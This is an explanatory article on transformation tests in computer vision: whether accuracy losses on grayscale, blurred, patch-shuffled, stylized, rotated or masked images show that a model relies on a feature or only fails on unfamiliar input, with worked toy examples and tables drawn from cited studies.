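# What an accuracy drop on altered images shows: feature reliance or unfamiliar input

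## Testing what a vision model uses by altering its images

A transformation test is a way to find out which aspects of a picture a computer vision model depends on. Researchers take a model that classifies photographs accurately, alter the photographs to remove one aspect, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. In a typical test, a classifier that does well on color photographs does worse on gray copies of them, and the researchers conclude that it "uses color".

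Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, ran this test on several collections of photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional neural network (CNN, a network that passes learned filters across an image), only on color photographs. On Oxford-Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, the network correctly classified 92.0% of the color test photographs and 16.9% of the gray copies. On STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks, accuracy fell only from 70.3% on color photographs to 64.1% on gray copies. Singh and colleagues concluded that CNNs are by default "highly colour dependent", and that the degree of dependence has more to do with the dataset than with the network's design.

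Other groups have found losses nearer the STL-10 end of the range. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks that sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories lost 4.81% accuracy on average when the photographs were turned gray, while human observers lost 1.88%. Losses can vary widely by class. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) breaks them down for GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet (a collection of over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes). On gray copies, accuracy fell by 67% for dishes and 60% for fruits, but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles. The training photographs showed vehicles in many colors, but tennis balls (down 58%) and lifeboats (down 84%) in only one color each.

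That pattern is good evidence that the model relies on color, because a general difficulty with gray images wouldn't obviously lower accuracy so much more on tennis balls than on vehicles. It isn't proof, because cars come in many colors. That variety makes color useless for recognizing a car, but it also makes a gray car less unusual among the training photographs, so both explanations predict that accuracy on cars will hold up.

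Researchers still commonly test models on gray copies of images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports the accuracy of nine ImageNet models on gray copies and describes grayscale as removing "only color information". Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, ran the test on a robot controller that turns camera frames and written instructions into arm movements. On one suite of simulated tasks, the controller succeeded in 81.2% of attempts with color frames and 0.0% with gray ones. A controller with the same design, trained on frames with randomly altered colors, succeeded in 79.4% of attempts with color frames and 80.1% with gray ones.

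Watanabe and colleagues attribute the collapse to the color features that the ordinary controller had learned. But they also remark that standard benchmarks rarely require a robot to tell same-shaped objects apart by color. If color had been only a helpful cue, the controller should have failed some attempts, not all of them. Its total failure suggests that it either located everything by color or could not handle gray images at all, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The color-augmented controller's unchanged performance is much easier to interpret, because it shows that this controller did not need color for those tasks. A test on a physical robot supported this. When the instruction was to pick a red or a blue ball of identical shape, the augmented controller succeeded in 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary one, and 90.2% of the augmented controller's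 failures came from grasping the wrong color.

### Training images, test images and the gap between them

A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labeled examples. The source of those examples, called the training distribution, affects which objects appear, their colors, how sharp the pictures are, and how much background they include. When researchers report that a classifier is 92% accurate, they have usually tested it on new images from the same source.

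Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training images and its test images. Gray copies of color photographs are a clear example. A digital color photograph stores three numbers for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the network takes all three as input. In a gray copy the three numbers are equal at every pixel, which is true of few if any photographs in a color training set.

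Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much their altered images differed from the originals. For each color channel, they compared how often each intensity occurs before and after the alteration, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. On STL-10, grayscale copies scored 0.06 and photographic negatives scored 0.3, so grayscale looks like the milder change. But comparing one channel at a time cannot show that all three channels have become identical, which is the most unusual thing about a gray image among color ones.

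In their other experiments, accuracy on gray flowers depended heavily on how the model had been trained. It rose from 16.9% to 64.8% when they took a network already trained on ImageNet and tuned it on color flowers. Adding a training phase with random color changes and switched color channels raised it to 85.4%, while accuracy on color flowers stayed at about 97%. Singh and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the networks had come to depend less on color. The gains fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that broader training made gray flowers more familiar.

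In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) found that their CNNs did badly on black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. They pointed out that CNNs tend to cope poorly with any large change in image statistics. The bad performance might therefore have little to do with the missing texture.

One remedy is to test a model that was trained on the altered images. A frozen model is trained on ordinary images and then tested on altered ones without further training, while a retrained model has the same architecture but is both trained and tested on altered images. Geirhos and colleagues tested both kinds on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph looks repainted in a random artistic style. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. By that measure, ResNet-50,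 a larger relative of ResNet-18, scored 92.9% on ordinary ImageNet. The frozen network scored 16.4% on the repainted photographs, and a new ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs scored 79.0%. Most of the repainted photographs evidently still contained enough information to identify the object, so missing information cannot explain most of the frozen network's failure.

### The usual transformations

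A property is an aspect of an image that can carry information about its class, such as color, texture, shape or a band of fine or coarse detail. A transformation is an operation that researchers apply to every test image to remove or weaken a property. Geirhos and colleagues call color or shape a "cue" and use "feature" only for what a network has learned internally, whereas Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, call the properties "features".

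The two groups also define texture somewhat differently. Burgert and colleagues define it as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture even though each bottle has a shape.

Grayscale conversion and channel shuffling both alter an image's color. Grayscale conversion replaces the three color values of each pixel with one brightness value. Singh and colleagues computed it as 0.29 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue, then copied the result into all three channels so that the network could accept the image. Channel shuffling keeps the three sets of values but assigns them to the wrong colors, for example by putting the green values in the red channel. A strawberry then turns an unnatural color, so channel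 shuffling tests the effect of misleading color rather than missing color, as grayscale does. On Singh and colleagues' flower images, channel shuffling lowered accuracy more than grayscale did, to 9.7% compared with 16.9%.

Filters can remove texture and fine detail. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, giving nearer pixels more weight. It is a low-pass filter, so it keeps gradual changes across an image (low spatial frequencies) and discards rapid ones (high spatial frequencies). A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine grain but discards broad areas of light and dark, so researchers can use it to test whether a model needs the coarse layout of a scene. Bilateral filtering also averages neighboring pixels, but gives little weight to those whose values differ sharply from the pixel being replaced. This flattens textures such as fur and brickwork but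 preserves strong edges, which is why Burgert and colleagues chose it as their main way of suppressing texture.

Researchers usually disrupt shape by patch shuffling, which cuts the image into a grid of square patches and rearranges them at random. Burgert and colleagues used a 3-by-3 grid to break up an object's overall outline and a 6-by-6 grid to break up its parts as well. They also used patch rotation, which turns each patch in place. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces shuffling with grid distortion, a smooth warp of the whole image, because shuffling leaves visible seams between patches.

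Stylization alters texture in a different way, using a style-transfer algorithm to redraw a photograph with the colors and brushwork of a painting while keeping the large contours. Geirhos and colleagues made their stylized version of ImageNet this way, using 79,434 paintings, so a lemur might have the texture of a painted seascape. The new texture carries hardly any information about the class. Like every transformation in this list, stylization also changes things other than its target, which here is texture.

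### Relative accuracy

A loss of ten points means more for a model that started at 40% than for one that started at 95%, so most researchers report relative accuracy, the share of the original accuracy that survives the transformation. The plain version is a ratio:

relative accuracy = A_sup / A_orig

Here A_orig is accuracy on the original images and A_sup is accuracy on the transformed ("suppressed") ones. The plain ratio has a flaw: a model that guesses at random still scores above zero. Burgert and colleagues therefore use a corrected version when they compare datasets with different numbers of classes:

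relative accuracy = (A_sup − A_chance) / (A_orig − A_chance)

A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of classes. The corrected score is 1 when the transformation leaves accuracy unchanged and 0 when accuracy falls to A_chance.

Suppose a transformation lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60%. The plain ratio is 60/95, or 0.63. With 16 classes, chance is 6.25%, and subtracting it from both accuracies gives 53.75/88.75, or 0.61, so the correction hardly matters. With two classes, chance is 50%, and the corrected ratio is 10/45, or 0.22.

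The table applies both formulas to the accuracies that Singh and colleagues report for ResNet-18 without any pretraining.

| Dataset | Classes | Color accuracy | Gray accuracy | Plain ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 (mixed objects) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
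| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Relative accuracy also depends on how researchers score an answer. In their 16-category test, Burgert and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the model gave the right category a total probability above 0.5. Under that rule, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 scored 0.276 on images shuffled in a 6-by-6 grid. When they accepted the model's top choice regardless of its probability, the score rose to 0.361. The transformations ranked the same under both rules, so the choice did not affect their argument, but it is a reason for caution when comparing relative accuracies across papers.

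### Why researchers alter images instead of reading heatmaps

An easier way to inspect a classifier is to compute a heatmap of the regions that most influenced its answer. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, derives this map from the gradients of the score for the predicted class. The heatmap shows where those regions are, but not whether the model used their color, texture, or edges.

Researchers have sometimes still inferred from a map which property the network used. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compares Grad-CAM maps from a network trained on ImageNet alone with maps from one also trained on texture-smoothed copies. The ImageNet-only maps were narrower and missed the object's outline, which the researchers took to suggest attention to texture. In one photograph, the map covered only a bird's body. But the body has a color and a curved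 edge as well as plumage, and the map could look the same whichever of these the network had used.

Heatmaps may draw people's attention away from properties that have no particular location. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw the maps talked more about highlighted parts, such as legs and outlines, relative to general attributes, such as color and image quality. The researchers warned that the maps might lead people to underrate attributes that matter but are not highlighted.

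Altering an image directly changes the property being tested. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to red objects and helped the model recognize strawberries. Neither gray photographs of strawberries nor photographs of unripe ones activated the unit, and GoogLeNet often misclassified both. The photographs of unripe strawberries are arguably better evidence because nobody had altered them.

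A trained model relies on a property if changing that property within its natural range, with everything else fixed, would change the model's answers on ordinary images. Strawberries vary from green to red, but they are never grayscale or divided into 36 shuffled squares. A transformation test therefore uses images outside the natural range to learn about the model's behavior within it. Jiang and colleagues add that the accuracy loss also reflects how much class information the transformation destroyed, whether or not the model relied on the property in question. The question is how much of the loss comes from the model's reliance on the missing property, how much from the loss of other useful information, and how much from the unfamiliarity of the images.

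## Why the same accuracy drop can have different causes

Turning photographs gray can lower a classifier's accuracy for three reasons. The classifier may have used color to tell the classes apart. It may have used something else that the conversion removed, such as the outline of a red berry among green leaves of the same brightness, which is clear in color but almost invisible in gray. Or the gray images may still contain everything the classifier used, but it fails because its training images included none like them. A single accuracy figure can't be used to tell these causes apart, and in real models they probably often occur together.

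Separating them takes three definitions. Think of an image as the property under test (say, color) plus everything else in the picture.

Reliance, as defined earlier, is a property of a trained model on ordinary images. Researchers can measure a model's reliance on color by counting how often its answer changes when they give an image the color of another image picked at random.

A property's informativeness depends only on the data, not on any trained model. It is the accuracy the best possible classifier could reach from the property alone, minus the accuracy of guessing. A highly informative property can still add no new information if the rest of the image contains the same information.

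A model's fragility to a particular transformation is the accuracy it loses on transformed images even though they still contain the information it uses.

### Splitting the drop into two gaps

Researchers who also train a new model on the transformed images have three accuracies to work with: the frozen model's A_orig and A_sup from the formulas above, and A_re, the accuracy of a retrained model on transformed images. The drop then splits in two:

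drop = A_orig − A_sup

information gap = A_orig − A_re

adaptation gap = A_re − A_sup

drop = information gap + adaptation gap

The last line holds for any three numbers, because A_re cancels. For the repainted version of ImageNet described earlier, it splits a drop of 76.5 points into an information gap of 13.9 and an adaptation gap of 62.6.

The information gap compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much the original model relied on a property. If the original model used only color, and the retrained model does equally well with shape, the information gap is zero even though the original model relied on color completely. The adaptation gap is all the accuracy that retraining recovers, so it doesn't measure fragility alone. Some of that accuracy may have been lost to fragility, and some to reliance on a property that the retrained model has replaced with another.

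### Two models with the same three scores

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show apples and half show pears. Of the apples, 90% are red and 90% are round. Of the pears, 90% are green and 90% are tapered. Color and shape vary independently within each kind of fruit, so 81% of apples are red and round, 9% are red and tapered, 9% are green and round, and 1% are green and tapered. The same percentages apply to pears with the colors and shapes swapped.

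Model A answers by color alone, outputting "apple" for red and "pear" for green. Model B answers by shape alone, except that it outputs "apple" for any gray input.

Both models score 90% on the color photographs, and neither could have learned a better rule from color and shape. Color and shape agree in 82% of the photographs, and their shared answer is right in 81% of all photographs. In the other 18% they disagree and each is right half the time, so no classifier using them can do better than chance there. The best classifier that uses both therefore scores 81 + 9 = 90%, the same as a classifier that uses only one.

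Both models score 50% on gray copies. Model A receives the same color value for every fruit, so it always gives the same answer and is right for half of them. Model B outputs "apple" every time and is also right for half. If Model A's fixed answer is also "apple", the two models agree on every gray image.

A new model of either design, trained on gray copies, can learn the shape rule and score 90%. For both models, the drop is 40 points, the information gap is 0 and the adaptation gap is 40. Model A's drop comes from reliance on color and Model B's from fragility, but the models can't be distinguished using these three accuracies.

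A different alteration does separate the two models, one that gives each photograph the color of another photograph chosen at random and leaves its shape alone. Half of the fruit is red, so the new color is red half the time, whatever the fruit. Model A's accuracy falls to 50%, and Model B's stays at 90%.

| Test | Model A (color) | Model B (shape, fails on gray) |
|---|---|---|
| Color photographs | 90% | 90% |
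| Gray copies, frozen model | 50% | 50% |
| Gray copies, retrained model | 90% | 90% |
| Color swapped at random | 50% | 90% |

The swap is a fair test here because it creates no new kind of image. Red tapered fruit and green round fruit already make up 18% of the original photographs, and the swap raises their share to 50%. The original photographs are enough to separate the models, since Model A calls a green round fruit a pear and Model B calls it an apple. But a researcher would have to compare individual answers rather than accuracy, because both models are right on exactly half of the fruit whose color and shape disagree. Swaps are harder with real photographs, since nobody can transfer color from one animal to another this cleanly.

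Lost information can also lower accuracy. Suppose the gray conversion erases the outline in a fifth of the photographs because the fruit and the table have the same brightness. Model C answers by shape, so it is 90% accurate on gray copies that keep the outline and guesses on the rest. It scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% on gray copies, and retraining cannot improve on that. Model C therefore has an information gap of 8 points even though it ignores whether the fruit is red or green. Model A uses only that color difference and has an information gap of zero.

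In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the removed inputs were informative or because the altered data came from a different distribution than the training data. They illustrate this with a linear model and artificial data in which only four of each example's 16 inputs contain any signal about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the frozen model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model lost no accuracy until they began removing the four informative inputs.

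Hooker and colleagues treat the frozen model's decline as a false sign of reliance. But all 16 inputs also share a common source of noise, and a least-squares fit uses the 12 signal-free inputs to help subtract that noise from the other four. The frozen model therefore did rely on those 12 inputs, in the sense defined above. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four that remained. Retraining correctly located the signal but led to the wrong conclusion about which inputs the original model used.

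### Images that are complete but unfamiliar

Real classifiers, like Model B, can lose accuracy on images that have lost no information. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees moves its pixels without deleting any, so rotating it back restores the original exactly. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, tested this rotation on pretrained ImageNet models, using all 50,000 validation images. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a much deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 53.4%.

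The table gives the accuracy loss in points for three alterations that keep every pixel. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another, whereas a CNN passes filters across the image.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Quarter turn | Upside-down flip | Mirror flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.4 | −24.6 | −0.2 |
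| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | −24.9 | −24.2 | −0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | −30.0 | −29.6 | −0.1 |

A mirror flip rearranges an image as thoroughly as an upside-down flip does, but only the mirrored image is familiar to these models. Animals and cars in photographs face left about as often as right, and standard training recipes also mirror images at random.

Other work supports the view that the information survives rotation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a method that turns rotated images upright before they reach a classifier. The paper compares this method with an oracle that knows the true angle, so anything the oracle loses must come from the rotating and cropping. The method came within 0.9 to 2.1% of the oracle.

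A model may rely on orientation, but its accuracy can also drop on rotated images because they are unfamiliar. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) tested a CNN that identified which of 27 cameras had taken a picture. The network scored 94.1%, and lost 9.6 points when the test images were rotated by 90 degrees. The paper concludes that the images contain directional information that the network had learned to exploit. However, a network trained on randomly rotated patches scored 93.2% on the original images and also coped with rotated ones. Its accuracy on the original images was only about one point lower without a fixed direction, which suggests that most of the 9.6-point drop came from familiar traces appearing in an unfamiliar direction.

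Applying the definition of reliance to ImageNet means looking at the natural range of orientation, which is a few degrees because photographs are often slightly tilted but rarely sideways. A 5-degree tilt lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by half a point and a 10-degree tilt lowered it by 1.2 points, and these small losses include the effect of cutting off the image's corners. Within the natural range, then, orientation hardly affects this model's accuracy.

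Rotation is an unusually clean alteration because it can be reversed and doesn't change an object's colors. Photographic negatives are also reversible, but they give every object a misleading color. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) reports much lower CNN accuracy on them. Most alterations also destroy information. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model trained on captioned images, by 9.4%. Broad training has therefore not made such models immune, but part of that loss must come from detail that the blur removed.

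### Blacked-out patches

Many methods for explaining a classifier's answer remove part of the image and check whether the answer changes. Since a CNN needs a complete rectangle of pixels, researchers usually paint the removed part black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects the answers. They called the errors that come from the black areas themselves missingness bias.

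They took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, divided each into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and removed increasing numbers of patches. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they deleted the patches from the input, which is possible because a transformer accepts any number of patches. They removed patches in random order, most important first, or least important first, and ranked importance using a saliency map of ResNet-50.

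When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the alteration added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. ViT-S mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

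ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost information. Jain and colleagues found further evidence by training new copies of both networks on images with half the patches removed at random. The new ResNet-50 changed its answers much less often than the standard one, while the new ViT-S behaved almost exactly like the standard ViT-S.

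Changing the filler did not solve the problem. Filling the patches with the dataset's average color or with random colors gave similar results to black. Blurring them reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify fully blurred images, so blurring had not really removed the patches. ViT-S performed worse with blacked-out patches than with deleted ones, but blacking out patches affected it less than ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when the masked patches are deleted from the input.

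The bias can make a removal test useless. LIME switches regions of an image on and off and ranks them by their effect on the network's answer. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, and compared the effect with removing regions ranked highest for other networks or regions picked at random. All of these changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate, because the damage from the black patches hid any difference between the regions that mattered and those that didn't. For the network retrained with missing patches, removing the regions ranked highest for that network changed its answers more often than removing the others.

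Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on altered images and on clean ones. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. In their example, a vision transformer correctly detects a tumor in a brain scan, then predicts "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan but leave the tumor visible. They correct much of the bias by adjusting only the model's output scores.

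A skew toward one class is a warning sign of fragility, but it does not prove it. In the fruit example, Models A and B each give a single answer to every gray image, and the divergence is one bit for both, although only Model B is fragile. The comparison with deleted patches and the retraining result are better evidence, because they show that the visible part of the image was enough to support a sensible answer.

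### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians face this problem with tables of data. To measure a variable's importance, they often shuffle its values across the rows and record how much worse the frozen model predicts. This is called permutation importance, and the color swap in the fruit example is the same operation.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Giles Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling a feature produces rows that could not exist. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks some men as pregnant. The model has no data near such rows, so it must extrapolate, and the measured importance depends on how it does that.

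In one simulation, an outcome depended on ten variables with known weights, and two of the variables had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, those two ranked above three others with the same weight, and frequently above one with a larger weight. Linear models ranked all ten correctly, because a straight line continues in the same direction where there are no data.

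In a simpler simulation, only the first of two correlated variables affected the outcome. A random forest learned this well where it had data. It had no data where one variable was high and the other low, so its predictions there came from distant training points and varied with the irrelevant variable. Shuffling the irrelevant variable moved many test points into those regions, so it looked important because the model was unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

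Hooker and Mentch instead recommend removing or shuffling the variable and training a new model, or replacing its values only with ones that are plausible given the rest of the row. These methods agree with each other, but they all give a variable less importance when it is correlated with another. For a linear model with two normally distributed inputs that have a correlation of 0.9, Hooker and Mentch's formulas imply that shuffling and retraining gives a variable only 19% of the importance that plain shuffling gives it, even if the model's weight on it is the same. This happens because the new model can get most of the information from the other variable, just as a model retrained on gray fruit can use shape instead of color.

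In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues are still working on the problem of impossible rows, such as children who are retired. One of their methods converts the values to a bell-shaped scale, predicts each variable from the others, and shuffles only the part the prediction leaves unexplained, so the new rows stay close to the real ones. The method is exact only if a particular statistical model, the Gaussian copula, describes how the variables depend on each other.

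Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that replacement values need not always fit the rest of the row. They distinguish the real object from the numbers that enter the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, so removing an input means intervening on it and leaving the others unchanged, even if the resulting combination never occurs in reality.

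Their simplest example is a function of two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. The function returns the first input and ignores the second. If the replacement values must fit the input that is kept, knowing the second input reveals the first, so the second receives a score of plus or minus 1/4 although the function never uses it. If the replacement values come from the overall distribution, the second input correctly receives a score of zero.

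The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Janzing and colleagues tested their claim on linear functions, the same kind of model for which Hooker and Mentch found shuffling safe. Plugging a combination that never occurs into a known formula is harmless, but a trained network's output on such a combination may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs. The fruit example avoids this problem only because color and shape disagree in 18% of the photographs. If every apple were red and round and every pear green and tapered, Models A and B would give the same answer to every ordinary photograph, and the swap would test them on fruit that neither had been trained on.

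### Is fragility a kind of reliance?

One could object that fragility is the same as reliance, because Model B fails without color and so needs it to work. In Janzing and colleagues' terms, someone intervened on the color values and the output changed.

For some purposes, the cause of the drop doesn't matter. Someone who wants to run a classifier on security cameras that switch to gray infrared images at night needs to know its accuracy on gray images, which is 50% for both models. Retraining on gray images also brings either model back to 90%.

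The difference matters for explaining and predicting how the models classify ordinary photographs. Someone told that Model B "uses color" would expect it to mistake green apples for pears, but only Model A makes that mistake. If a shop begins to stock as many green apples as red ones and as many red pears as green ones, Model A's accuracy on full-color photographs falls to 50%, while Model B's stays at 90%.

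The objection is partly right, because whether a failure counts as reliance depends on the natural range of the property, which in turn depends on the collection of images. If one photograph in a hundred were black and white, gray would be a natural value of color, and Model B's failure on those photographs would count as reliance by the definition above. A researcher who claims that a model relies on color therefore has to specify which images count as ordinary.

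## What grayscale, filtering, patch shuffling and stylization remove and add

Every standard transformation removes more than the property it targets, and most also add something that wasn't in the original photograph. In the fruit example, converting to gray erased some outlines along with the color. How often that happens with real photographs depends partly on the grayscale formula.

### Grayscale and channel shuffling

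The brightness that grayscale conversion gives a pixel, called luminance, is a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values (R, G and B, each from 0 to 255). scikit-image's *RGB to grayscale*, a documentation page for a widely used image-processing library, gives this formula:

Y = 0.2125 R + 0.7154 G + 0.0721 B

Grayscale conversion can remove an object's outline along with its color. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), becomes 0.2125 × 255 = 54.2, and a dark green, (0, 76, 0), becomes 0.7154 × 76 = 54.4. Both round to 54, so a berry of that red has no visible outline against a leaf of that green.

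Which outlines disappear in grayscale depends on the conversion formula. Kornia, an image-processing library for deep learning, uses default weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, almost the same as those of Singh and colleagues. With these weights the red becomes 76 and the dark green 45, so the berry stays visible. But a medium green, (0, 130, 0), also becomes 76, so the outline between it and pure red disappears.

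Geirhos and colleagues converted images to grayscale with the scikit-image function, and their CNNs recognized gray objects about as well as colored ones. But their photographs showed each object on a white background, which converts to 255, so almost any object keeps its outline. The result is weak evidence about scenes in which the object and its surroundings are equally bright.

A researcher can look for lost outlines by comparing the edges in each color channel with those in the gray copy. At the border of the berry, the red channel changes by 255 and the green channel by 76, while the gray copy doesn't change. *Image Acquisition Device for Smart-City Access Control Applications Based on Iris Recognition* repeats another source's estimate that 90% of edges are about the same in gray and color images. The other 10% are probably concentrated in pictures where color is most useful, such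 as red fruit among leaves.

The choice of grayscale formula can also affect accuracy. *Color-to-Grayscale* (Kanan and Cottrell, 2012) compared thirteen conversion methods on faces, objects and textures, using the hand-designed image descriptors that were common before deep learning. One simple method generally worked best for faces and objects, and two worked well for textures. In pathology images of tissue, *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* found clear differences in brightness and contrast between gray versions that may look alike to people.

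Converting an image to grayscale also has the side effect of making its color channels identical. If a filter in a network's first layer subtracts the green channel from the red, its output on a gray copy is zero everywhere, and the later layers receive that unusual input. Comparing edges won't reveal this, since it happens even when every outline survives.

Channel shuffling avoids both problems. Two colors that differ before the shuffle still differ after it, so no edge vanishes, and the three channels stay distinct. But it adds false colors. Burgert and colleagues describe it as disrupting color correlations "without altering intensity", which is true of the average of the three channels but not of luminance. If pure red becomes pure green, its luminance by the scikit-image formula rises from 54 to 182. A dark flower can therefore become bright, and a model that ignores hue but uses light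 and dark could lose accuracy. White, gray and black areas don't change, so shuffling alters some photographs more than others.

### Blur and bilateral filtering

A blur weakens fine contours as well as fine texture. Burgert and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which leaves a line one pixel wide with about a fifth of its contrast, whether the line is a hair in a cat's coat (texture) or a spoke in a bicycle wheel (shape). It also turns a sharp outline into a gradual transition several pixels wide.

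Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version of ImageNet. The network trained on repainted images mostly followed shape when shape and texture disagreed, and it coped better with almost every distortion they tried. But low-pass filtering, which blurs images, hurt it more than it hurt the ordinary network. If blur removed only texture, the network that depended less on texture should have lost less accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually many high frequencies and that the network relied on sharp edges. So blur may have removed contours the network needed, or it may have made the images look unlike its training set.

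Bilateral filtering preserves contours better, but only where contrast is high. It smooths away the weak edge between a brown dog and a brown sofa as it does fur, but keeps a zebra's stripes because their edges are strong. It also leaves flat regions with crisp borders, which are more typical of illustrations than of photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some texture-like detail can remain and that the smoothing itself may affect a model.

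Subtracting a filtered image from the original shows what the filter removed. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) did this with edge-enhancing diffusion, which smooths within regions but hardly across their borders. The difference image was meant to contain only texture, but the researchers could still recognize the shapes of most of the objects in it, so they also made a version with shuffled patches to break the shapes up.

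### Patch shuffling

Patch shuffling on a 6-by-6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into squares about 37 pixels wide, which can hold much more than texture. Researchers nonetheless often treat shuffling as a way to remove shape and keep texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, describes it as preserving the texture inside each patch while "selectively destroying the global shape information".

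Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which classify an image only from small patches, and looked for the patches that gave the strongest evidence for each class. For flamingos, these patches showed the beak. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. Beaks and fingers are small shapes, and many would stay intact inside a 37-pixel square.

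Shuffling also damages local detail. In an image of this size, only about 2.5% of the possible positions for a window of 33 by 33 pixels, the largest that Brendel and Bethge tested, lie entirely inside one square of the 6-by-6 grid. At all other positions, the window crosses a border and mixes content from different parts of the photograph. For windows of 9 by 9 pixels, about 66% of positions avoid the borders. A network that used only 33-pixel details and ignored their arrangement would therefore receive altered input almost everywhere, so a large accuracy drop under 6-by-6 shuffling doesn't show that a network combines distant parts of an object.

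Patch shuffling also creates straight, regularly spaced edges at the patch borders and can put fur directly next to sky. Jiang and colleagues add that it mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background.

Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the patch borders separately. They shuffled an image's patches, cut out a strip two pixels wide along every border, and pasted the strips onto the unshuffled original, which produced an intact photograph covered by a grid of lines. The scores below appear to be relative accuracies, because one of them (0.957) is higher than that model's accuracy on unaltered images. ConvNeXt V2 is a newer CNN.

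| Model | Lines only, 4×4 | Shuffled, 4×4 | Lines only, 8×8 | Shuffled, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.809 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

Shuffling always reduced accuracy more than the lines did, and Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the borders alone don't explain the loss, though they may explain a lot of it. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the lines alone produced about 80% of the shuffling loss on the 4-by-4 grid and 68% on the 8-by-8 grid. For ConvNeXt V2 on the 8-by-8 grid, they produced only 14%. So two models can lose the same accuracy to shuffling for quite different reasons, as these two do on the 8-by-8 grid. The lines also do more than add edges. On the 8-by-8 grid they cover about 12% of the pixels and cut through real contours,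 as Burgert and colleagues point out.

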